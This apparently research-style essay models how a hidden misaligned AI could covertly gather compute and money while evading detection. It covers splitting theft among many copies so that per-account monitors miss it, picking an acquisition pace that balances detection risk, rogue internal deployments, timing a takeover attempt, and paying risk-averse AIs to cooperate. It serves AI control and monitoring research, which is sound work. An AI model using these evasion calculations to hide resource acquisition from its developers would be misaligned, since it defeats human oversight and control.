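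The claim that faster acquisition raises the chance of detection holds best where a monitor measures a flow and knows its normal level. Nuclear material accounting supports it most strongly, because its statistics don't depend on which thieves got caught. The evidence from cartels and insider traders is weaker, because it shows what offenders feared rather than what got them caught.

Speed matters less when discovery comes from a colleague's tip, a financial crisis or an old file, because those risks depend mainly on how many people know and how long the activity lasts. The monitor therefore partly determines how strong the tradeoff is. A developer can create a strong tradeoff by comparing an AI's compute use with a known budget every hour. The tradeoff is much weaker when an AI gathers influence, because influence has no known baseline.

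### An insider without a private life

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models in sensitive government work pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. Both have authorised access that they could misuse. The US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users, yet most American rules on insider risk still refer to "a person". *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) makes a similar point by replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition of insider risk used for employees.

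This comparison works well for the harm an insider can do but less well for detection, because much of what exposes human insiders comes from their lives outside work or from the people around them.

In ACFE's study of workplace fraud, 39% of fraudsters lived beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. Living beyond one's means has been the most common warning sign in every edition since 2008. An AI has no personal spending or debts that could expose it in this way. Some human spies also avoid conspicuous spending, as Montes did by living on her salary. But an AI that wants to grow has to use more compute, and if it can't get enough from its developer, it has to find another supplier.

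An AI may not need accomplices either, in which case it would have no partner to report it. Two or more people took part in 49% of ACFE's cases, and any of them could have confessed or told a friend. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, since frauds by groups had the same median duration as frauds by individuals. An AI might also need people for physical tasks. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, which compares human spies with AIs that secretly work against their developers, points out that spies can do such tasks themselves, while an AI might have to persuade someone else to do them. Each person it approached could report it.

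Human colleagues provide another safeguard because most of them are honest. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that even 10% of an AI company's employees would be spies. If 10% were, the chance that three randomly chosen reviewers were all spies would be one in a thousand. Copies of an AI can't offer the same assurance, because a model that is misaligned in one setting may well be misaligned in others. Three copies reviewing a fourth may therefore be no more reliable than one.

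A developer can watch an AI far more closely than an employer can watch its staff. Spies can go home, meet their handlers and make plans that no camera records, whereas a developer can store everything an AI reads and writes and search it years later. But Redwood Research expects AIs to take many more actions than human spies, which makes a few harmful ones harder to find. Suppose an employee takes 100 recorded actions a day and an AI takes 100,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 actions covers ten days of the employee's work but only 1% of one day of the AI's. Software can read the rest, but with more false alarms.

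Full logs also exist only while an AI runs on systems that someone records. Bollinger and colleagues explain that outsiders can see less as an agent moves from cloud services to local machines. They rate an AI's spread across computing infrastructure as hard to monitor from public sources, but much easier with a regulator's access to private data. An AI could leave a more complete record than any human thief while it worked for its developer, but almost no record after it left.

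### Paying for compute

Money is of limited use to an AI until the AI converts it into another resource. If an AI buys compute, a bank or payment company may see the payment and the cloud provider sees the customer, much as Ames's spending left records outside the CIA.

A seller of compute can ask who the customer is and where the payment came from even if it doesn't know that money is missing, and these questions work as well for a small order as for a large one. Bollinger and colleagues recommend looking at unusual bills and patterns in compute purchases alongside network traffic, but note that no single institution currently combines this evidence to look for AIs that have escaped control.

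The size of the market makes such purchases harder to notice. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. Much of the rest belonged to other large technology companies, but a cloud provider with many thousands of customers would have little reason to notice the size of an order for 80 chips.

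An AI could also avoid conversion by using its developer's machines. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that gains extra compute over several weeks through requests that look legitimate. Monitoring the amount of compute used does reveal the agent, but too late, because copies are already running elsewhere when researchers try to isolate it. The developer would have had the best chance of catching the agent earlier, by comparing the compute each project used with the work it produced.

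### The arithmetic of copies

A human thief who wants to work faster has to take more at a time or recruit someone. Carlsmith points out that software is far easier to duplicate than a brain, so an AI might be able to run more copies of itself instead. Each copy could then take so little that no single account looked unusual.

Dividing the taking among many copies helps an AI stay hidden only if the monitor looks at each account separately. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 accounts whose monthly compute use varies independently, each with a standard deviation of s, and a copy takes s/10 a month through each account. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test of one account has only a 6% chance of detecting the copy. Across all the accounts, the copies take 100s, while the standard deviation of total ordinary use is only about 32s, so a test of the total has a 94% chance of detecting them. Adding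 across accounts reduces noise relative to the amount taken, just as adding across months does, but it gives a result after one month.

In practice, activity on different accounts often rises and falls together, for example when many customers are busy in the same week. If this shared variation is a tenth as large as each account's own variation, the chance of detection drops from 94% to about 24%. The monitor also has to know which accounts to add up. If the 1,000 accounts are scattered among a million others and the monitor can only test the total, the chance of detection falls back to 6%, even without any shared variation. A developer can easily group the activity of its own model, but a cloud provider may not know which accounts belong together, and can't see accounts held with its competitors.

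More copies also mean more chances for someone to find one. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of discovery per month, the chance that nobody finds any of them in a month is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

It falls to 5% over three months. A single copy with the same monthly risk would have a 98.8% chance of lasting a year.

Researchers have also applied the formula that described tips from colleagues to conspiracies. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modelled how the chance of exposure depends on the number of people involved and the time elapsed, using known scandals to estimate the risk. A correction by Grimes (2016) fixed an equation that was valid only if the number of conspirators stayed constant. When the number changes, the risk has to be added up over time.

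When copies of an AI can each be discovered independently, the total risk of discovery depends on the combined months they spend in hiding. A thousand copies working for one month face the same total risk as one copy working for 1,000 months, or 83 years. Running more copies therefore saves time without reducing this risk, though it does reduce risks that depend on the calendar, such as a financial crisis or a new law. An AI that starts with one copy and doubles the number every month has about a 36% chance of getting through ten months, and half of the total risk falls in the tenth, when there are 512 copies.

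The effect of discovering one copy depends on whether it exposes the others. An agency that catches one spy may still know nothing about the rest. Redwood Research argues that catching a scheming AI even once might help enormously, because the developer can then study its behaviour experimentally. If one discovery always exposed all 1,000 copies, the group would have about a six in a million chance of surviving a year. If each discovery had only a 10% chance of exposing the others, and the AI replaced every copy it lost, the group's chance would be 30%, and at 1% it would be 89%. A developer that treats each incident as an isolated fault therefore loses much of the advantage a discovery gives it.

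These calculations assume that the copies' risks are independent, which is unlikely. Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, and the same monitoring system may watch all of them. Correlation makes discoveries come in clusters, so a month with no discoveries becomes more likely even if the average risk per copy stays at 0.1%:

| How the risks of 1,000 copies are related | None found in a month | None found in a year |
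|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 0.0006% |
| Each month, an even chance that the risk per copy is 0.2% or zero | 57% | 0.1% |
| An even chance that the risk per copy is always 0.2% or always zero | 57% | 50% |
| The monitor finds all the copies or none | 99.9% | 98.8% |

The third row may be the most realistic, because a monitor may be unable to recognise what the copies are doing. In that case, it will miss them however many there are and however long they run, so a year without alarms is only weak evidence of safety. Adding a second monitoring system that works differently from the first would reduce this risk more than waiting longer.

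Correlation can also hurt the AI. In the last row, the copies usually all escape detection, but when the monitor finds one, it finds all 1,000. In the first row, the monitor finds about one copy a month, and a developer that failed to connect the discoveries would leave nearly all the others running.

### How much would be enough to matter

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's 2024 work on autonomous replication, an AI that sustains itself has to earn money to fund its operations, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to obstacles such as security measures. These tasks have no stated price, but the cost of compute gives a rough idea of the scale.

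Suppose that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and that one server with eight of them can run a capable model. The server then costs about $12,000 a month. The larger rows in this table use Epoch AI's estimates:

| Compute | H100 chips | Rent per month | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | $12,000 | Workplace fraud costs $9,400 a month overall |
| 100 servers | 800 | $1.2 million | Ames's total of about $2.5 million would last two months |
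| 1% of the compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | up to 40,000 | up to $58 million | Madoff's scheme grew by about $450 million a month, much of it fictitious |
| 1% of the world's AI compute | 160,000 | $234 million | About half the growth of Madoff's scheme |

Running one server would thus cost about as much as an ordinary workplace fraud takes, and less than the typical executive thief steals. The median fraud in ACFE's study caused a total loss of $104,000, which would pay for about nine months of server time. Evidence from human cases suggests that thieves sometimes take such amounts for years without being discovered.

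Competing with a leading AI company would be harder to hide. Even 1% of the three companies' compute could cost more in a month than Ames received in his whole career. A customer spending that much would be important to any cloud provider, and a theft that large would show up in almost any company's accounts. Of the human cases here, only Madoff's scheme involved larger monthly sums, but it consisted largely of invented balances, and an AI would need real compute.

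These figures could be far too low or too high. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. If a model needed ten servers, renting them would cost about $117,000 a month, well above what workplace fraud usually takes in that time. But a server can usually handle many tasks at once, so the cost per working copy could be much lower than the cost per server. An AI might also earn money by doing useful work, and then no victim would notice a loss, though the seller of compute would still see the purchase.

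An AI inside a developer may not need to pay rent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR studied the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided, along with confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

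This differed considerably from an assessment a few months earlier. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly two hours and 17 minutes, far short of the weeks-long tasks thought necessary for autonomous replication. The two assessments measure different things, since starting a small deployment on a company's own machines is easier than surviving outside the company. Companies could also withdraw from METR's study without a public announcement, so one with worrying results could have left. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

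## Whether patience helps an AI stay hidden

An AI that began with one stolen server would need a long time to become powerful, so its prospects depend partly on whether it can wait. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues in his essay for IAI that it can, because an AI doesn't age and decades may mean little to it. In his scenario, it would first build trust and make itself useful in energy grids, finance, health care and supply chains. People would come to depend on it, and by the time it acted openly they could no longer resist effectively.

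This argument is strongest for an AI that gains only influence while it waits, because each year of good work gives people another reason to trust it.

Alexey Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an AI which has escaped from its developer would struggle to wait. It would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and each task interferes with the others. Large training runs would improve it but make it easier to notice. Gathering money and compute would also expose it and take time away from improving. It could alternate between the three tasks, but would then progress more slowly than an AI with open access to compute. A reader objected that secret training runs are not difficult, since outsiders know nothing about how several small AI laboratories train their models. Turchin replied that the data centres presumably know who their customers are.

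Turchin accepts that a slow plan would work in a static world, but he argues that a hidden AI has rivals, and being overtaken could ruin its plans as thoroughly as being caught. The rival he considers most dangerous is an AI that pretends to be aligned and allies itself with the owner of a large AI company, because such an AI would get its compute openly.

Both arguments could be right, because Yampolskiy's AI is a trusted product and Turchin's has escaped and is hiding. But a trusted product can also lose its position if its developer replaces it with a newer model.

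### What waiting costs

People use "patience" to mean three different things: having no preference for earlier gains, facing little risk of losing everything while waiting, and holding resources that keep their value relative to what others hold. An AI without a human lifespan might well have no preference for earlier gains, but a developer could still delete it while it waits, or a rival could accumulate resources faster.

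Each of the three has a yearly rate. Let ρ be the pure time preference, λ the risk of losing everything and g the rate at which a fixed stock loses relative value. A unit of resources that the AI holds for t years is then worth today

e^(−ρt) × e^(−λt) × e^(−gt) = e^(−(ρ + λ + g)t)

The three rates add up to the effective discount rate. If the risk of replacement is 0.7 a year, about half of all AIs survive each year, because e^(−0.7) is about 0.5. An AI in that position gains little from having no time preference:

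| Situation | Time preference | Risk of loss | Loss of relative value | Effective discount rate | Value today of 100 units held for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and impatient | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.07 | 70 |
| Secure and patient | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 90 |
| Replaceable and impatient | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Replaceable and patient | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| Replaceable and patient, with rivals that double every year | 0 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.1 |

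The effective discount rate also affects how fast a hidden AI should gather resources. Suppose that the detection hazard is ar², so that it grows with the square of the rate of acquisition r, as the evidence against a steady thief does. An AI that needs a total of G takes G/r years to gather it. If D is its effective discount rate before counting the risk of detection, the present value of succeeding is proportional to

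exp(−(D + ar²) × G/r)

This is highest when r = √(D/a), the pace at which the detection hazard ar² equals the effective discount rate D. An AI with an effective discount rate of 0.70 therefore does best by going about six times as fast as one with a rate of 0.02 and accepting 35 times the detection hazard.

Removing a 5% time preference would lead an AI that is secure from replacement to slow its accumulation of resources by nearly half, but a replaceable AI would slow by only about 3%. A developer that often replaces its models therefore gives a hidden AI a reason to accumulate resources faster, which makes it easier to catch.

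### Opportunities that may not last

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the same choice for a government that has a secret way into another country's computers. The government can use it now or save it for a more important occasion, but the target may find and fix the flaw in the meantime. The model uses these quantities:

- The stakes are how much a successful use would be worth this year. The government knows this year's stakes but only the probabilities of future ones.
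- The stealth S is the chance that the resource still works next year if the government uses it now.
- The persistence P is the chance that it still works next year if the government doesn't use it.
- The discount factor w works as in Harrington's cartel model, with one year as the period.

The government chooses a threshold T and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least T. If q is the chance of this in any year, and G is the average gain when it happens, the value V of the resource satisfies

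V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers years in which the government uses the resource, and the second covers years in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and that using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year, so that S = P/2. The formula gives these values, with the best threshold for each case in bold:

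| Threshold | P = 1, w = 0.9 | P = 1, w = 0.99 | P = 0.5, w = 0.9 | P = 0.5, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | 6.93 | 4.516 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 7.89 | **4.520** | **4.71** |
| 3 | 7.50 | 8.82 | 4.29 | 4.50 |
| 4 | **7.69** | 9.71 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 7.33 | 10.48 | 2.93 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 5.71 | **10.81** | 1.70 | 1.85 |

If an unused resource never expires, patience matters a lot. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the best threshold from 4 to 6, so the government waits for an occasion that comes every six years on average instead of every two. But if the resource has only an even chance of surviving each year, the best threshold stays at 2 even if the government doesn't discount the future at all. That persistence of 0.5 is about the same as a replacement risk of 0.7 a year.

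Rare but very important occasions make waiting more worthwhile. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a perfectly patient government whose resource has a persistence of 0.5 should wait for stakes of at least 4, which means it would still act in four years out of six.

Axelrod and Iliev conclude that when the stakes never change, the best policy is to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible, and give the example of criminals who exploit stolen credit card details. Covert accumulation resembles this case, because £1,000 taken this month is worth about as much as £1,000 taken next month. The case for patience is therefore stronger for a single decisive act than for gathering resources.

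In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the model never properly defines the stakes and leaves out the losses that follow discovery. They add that next year's stakes usually depend on this year's. Their own model subtracts losses from gains. When gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the best choice is to act at once or never, because waiting only reduces the possible gain. For an AI, this would mean either stealing from the start or behaving well throughout.

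In the model, later dates can be best when gains rise and fall at random. However, the simulations selected the best date based on how the gains had turned out, which no real decision-maker could know in advance.

### Replacement, rivals and a moving baseline

A replacement risk of 0.7 a year corresponds to an average life of about 17 months, which is realistic for a commercial model. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. Other models last longer. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested five generations of OpenAI models that were still available, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6.

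Retiring a model doesn't necessarily destroy it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Stored weights can't gather resources, but someone could run them again. Copies outside the developer's control could keep working, although each would add to the risk of discovery.

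A hidden AI would benefit from a successor with the same goals. If each replacement has a 90% chance of sharing its predecessor's goals, the risk of losing everything falls from 0.7 to 0.07 a year. Time preference then matters more, because cutting it from 5% to zero lowers the effective discount rate from 0.12 to 0.07. If a training method produces the same unintended goal every time, successive models could share that goal without communicating. But each AI would have to care about what its successor achieves. An AI that valued only the resources it controlled would lose everything when its developer replaced it.

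Because frontier AI is growing, an AI that needs to compete loses more by waiting. This doesn't apply to an AI that only wants to keep one server running. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a hidden set of chips that provides 1% of the compute for a leading training run would provide 0.25% a year later and less than 0.02% after three years. This loss of relative value alone adds about 1.4 to the effective annual discount rate. Saved money loses less than saved chips because computing gets cheaper, but rivals' budgets are growing too.

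While an AI waits, monitoring could improve because developers add alarms, or weaken because operators come to trust the AI. Better monitoring is worse for an AI that has already stolen something than for one that has only waited.

Ordinary AI activity is also growing, which makes a small theft harder to see. Suppose that the noise in a monthly balance doubles every year while a thief takes the same amount d each month. If s is the noise at the start, the evidence from month t is

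(d/s)² × 2^(−t/6)

The evidence each month adds shrinks so quickly that the total from all future months is only about 9.2 × (d/s)². A monitor who watched forever would learn no more than one who watched for about nine months with steady noise. In the nuclear example, a loss of 5 units a month had a 90% chance of being detected within 34 months if the noise was steady. Here, the chance would never exceed about 45%.

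Growth in ordinary activity can help hide an AI that seeks only a fixed amount of resources. But if its rivals' resources also double every year, that fixed amount loses half its relative value each year. To keep up, the AI would have to double the amount it takes each year. Its theft would then stand out from the noise as clearly as before, and the square-root limit would again apply, relative to the noise.

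### Experiments on time preference

Some researchers have tried to measure how patient language models are. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. People's answers to such questions usually fit the formula

present value = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

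where a higher k means less patience. Human comparison groups had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 100 days worth about $43 today. The models' values were three to eight times lower. At a fifth of the human value, the same $100 would be worth about $79.

These preferences were unstable. When the models reasoned step by step, one with 4 billion parameters became more impatient and one with 8 billion became more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between roughly $11–80 sooner and $25–85 later. Most models' willingness to wait did not rise consistently as the reward for waiting grew or the delay shortened, so they did not behave as if they had a discount rate.

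It is also unclear whose preferences the questionnaires measure. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model had to explain its choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a slightly smaller sum sooner. The model answered that it had no preference of its own and had estimated a typical human discount rate. This explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, but it is plausible that the model was imitating human answers. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later, so it measures how patient their advice is rather than what they want for themselves.

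Another test by Rios-Sialer's team comes closer to measuring planning. The team offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years, with a deadline for using the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model that the team studied most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on which option was presented first. Only some of the most advanced models, including o3, GPT-5.4 and several Claude models, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.

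Adding a signal to the small model's internal activity could also change its preference. The strongest useful signal multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. If this works in larger models, developers might be able to shorten an AI's time horizon or notice when it lengthens.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would keep a goal for years. The models answered questions about small sums or imaginary investments in single conversations, with no risk of being replaced. Inconsistent answers are some evidence against a stable long-term plan. But a consistent answer about $100 next month is almost no evidence about hidden goals, especially if a misaligned model has a reason to give the answer its developers want.

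### When taking the risk is worthwhile

Carlsmith writes in a later essay that his earlier work was too vague about when an AI would find seeking power worthwhile, and he sets out several conditions. An AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra compute, let alone use it.

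A time horizon differs from a discount rate. An AI that cares equally about every day until Friday, and about nothing after that, applies no discount within its horizon but has no reason to save for next year. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for building AIs with unlimited horizons, since many useful tasks are short. But customers may want an AI to help a company grow over five years, and an AI trained to avoid harm might come to care about the distant future without anyone intending it.

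Even an AI with a long horizon must find the risk worth taking. Carlsmith compares its best plan for going rogue, which means seeking power in ways its developers didn't intend, with its best alternative. If the plan has a chance p of success, his comparison amounts to going rogue when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

A is the AI's ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain. I is its inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do, such as lying. F is its aversion to failure, and S is its satisfaction with the alternative. With A = 10, I = 1, F = 4 and S = 3, the AI needs a 54% chance of success. If waiting halves A, it needs an 88% chance. Waiting helps such an AI only if its chance of success rises faster than that power loses value.

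Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI risk avoid weighing a takeover attempt against its alternatives by assuming that an AI could take over very easily. The possibility of failure then matters little, and even a slight ambition is enough to motivate an attempt. When an AI is less powerful, developers can change every factor in this decision. Better monitoring lowers the AI's chance of success, and an acceptable alternative makes the risk less attractive.

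An AI about to be replaced may have little to lose from failure. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when their budget runs out. The risk of running out can make an agent cautious, but it can also become reckless because losses beyond its remaining budget don't affect it.

In one example, an AI assistant has a budget of 10 points and one answer left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an expected score of 7. A more extreme answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an expected score of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than its 10 points, so the expected scores become 8 and 9, and it chooses the extreme answer. A misaligned AI that had waited for years might also take a large risk just before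 retirement, so developers have reason to watch models closely then.

### Paying AIs that dislike risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of money or compute less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a modest payment that it trusted to a gamble on taking over the world. The proposal uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures how strongly it dislikes risk. With α = 0.01, the first few hundred dollars provide nearly all the utility the AI could ever get.

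Suppose this AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A payment worth about $394 today would be enough, whereas a risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The risk of being replaced considerably raises the wage needed to keep the AI cooperating. If that risk is 0.7 a year and wages stop at replacement, the AI may end up with almost nothing, and the required wage rises to about $9.60 a day, ignoring time preference. A developer could avoid this increase by paying a lump sum, or by continuing to spend money on the AI's goals after retiring it.

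The price of an AI's cooperation also depends on how risk-averse the AI is. Mikaelson's team offered models a choice between a sure amount and a coin flip that paid either less or more than that amount. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected payout for certainty when the stakes averaged $10, and about 15% when they averaged $10 million. Over the same increase in stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. In Forethought's formula, giving up 15% at the highest stakes corresponds to an α of about 0.00000013. Buying that AI's cooperation on the terms above would cost about $31 million rather than $394.

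That estimate relies on taking answers about imaginary dollars literally. The same researchers ran another version in which a model's winnings determined how many computer chips it or another AI would get, how strongly its responses would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person would receive. Eighteen of the 20 reliable changes in behaviour were towards more caution, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change its choices at all. Every gamble had even odds, whereas a hidden AI might face a small chance of an enormous gain. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does as an agent.

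One objection to Forethought's proposal is that an AI almost certain of winning would still rebel, because it would trust its own chances more than any promise. Forethought replies that developers could first make deals with less powerful AIs, paying them to reveal their goals or do safety research. Another objection is that a patient AI might save its wages and gradually take control. Forethought replies that the wages are tiny, and that a risk-averse AI would avoid the risky investments it needed to get rich. A third objection is that outsiders could offer the AI more money. Forethought replies that the AI would care more about whether they would pay than about how much.

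Covert theft is a more serious problem for the proposal than open rebellion. Suppose an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With risk aversion of α = 0.01 it cooperates, but if α is above about 0.07 it steals. Training that makes an AI too risk-averse could therefore encourage small, safe thefts, which are the hardest to detect. If the AI could steal $394 with a 99% chance of success, it would prefer that to a 51% chance of being paid the same amount, at any level of risk aversion. Paying AIs can't replace monitoring, because payment only works if it is a safer source of money than stealing.

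Whether such training works in practice is still uncertain. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if they had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. On questions in the standard format, the two Gemma models learned this much more readily than the two Qwen models. But when the format changed, for example by making the model act through a software tool, the best versions of the Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on standard questions.

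The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to check its degree of risk aversion. Earlier experiments that Dhoot and colleagues summarise found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over only partly to enormous stakes, and researchers can't safely test it by giving an AI a real opportunity to take over. The risk-aversion training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. A misaligned AI with that preference would be less likely to plan for decades but more inclined to steal a small amount now.
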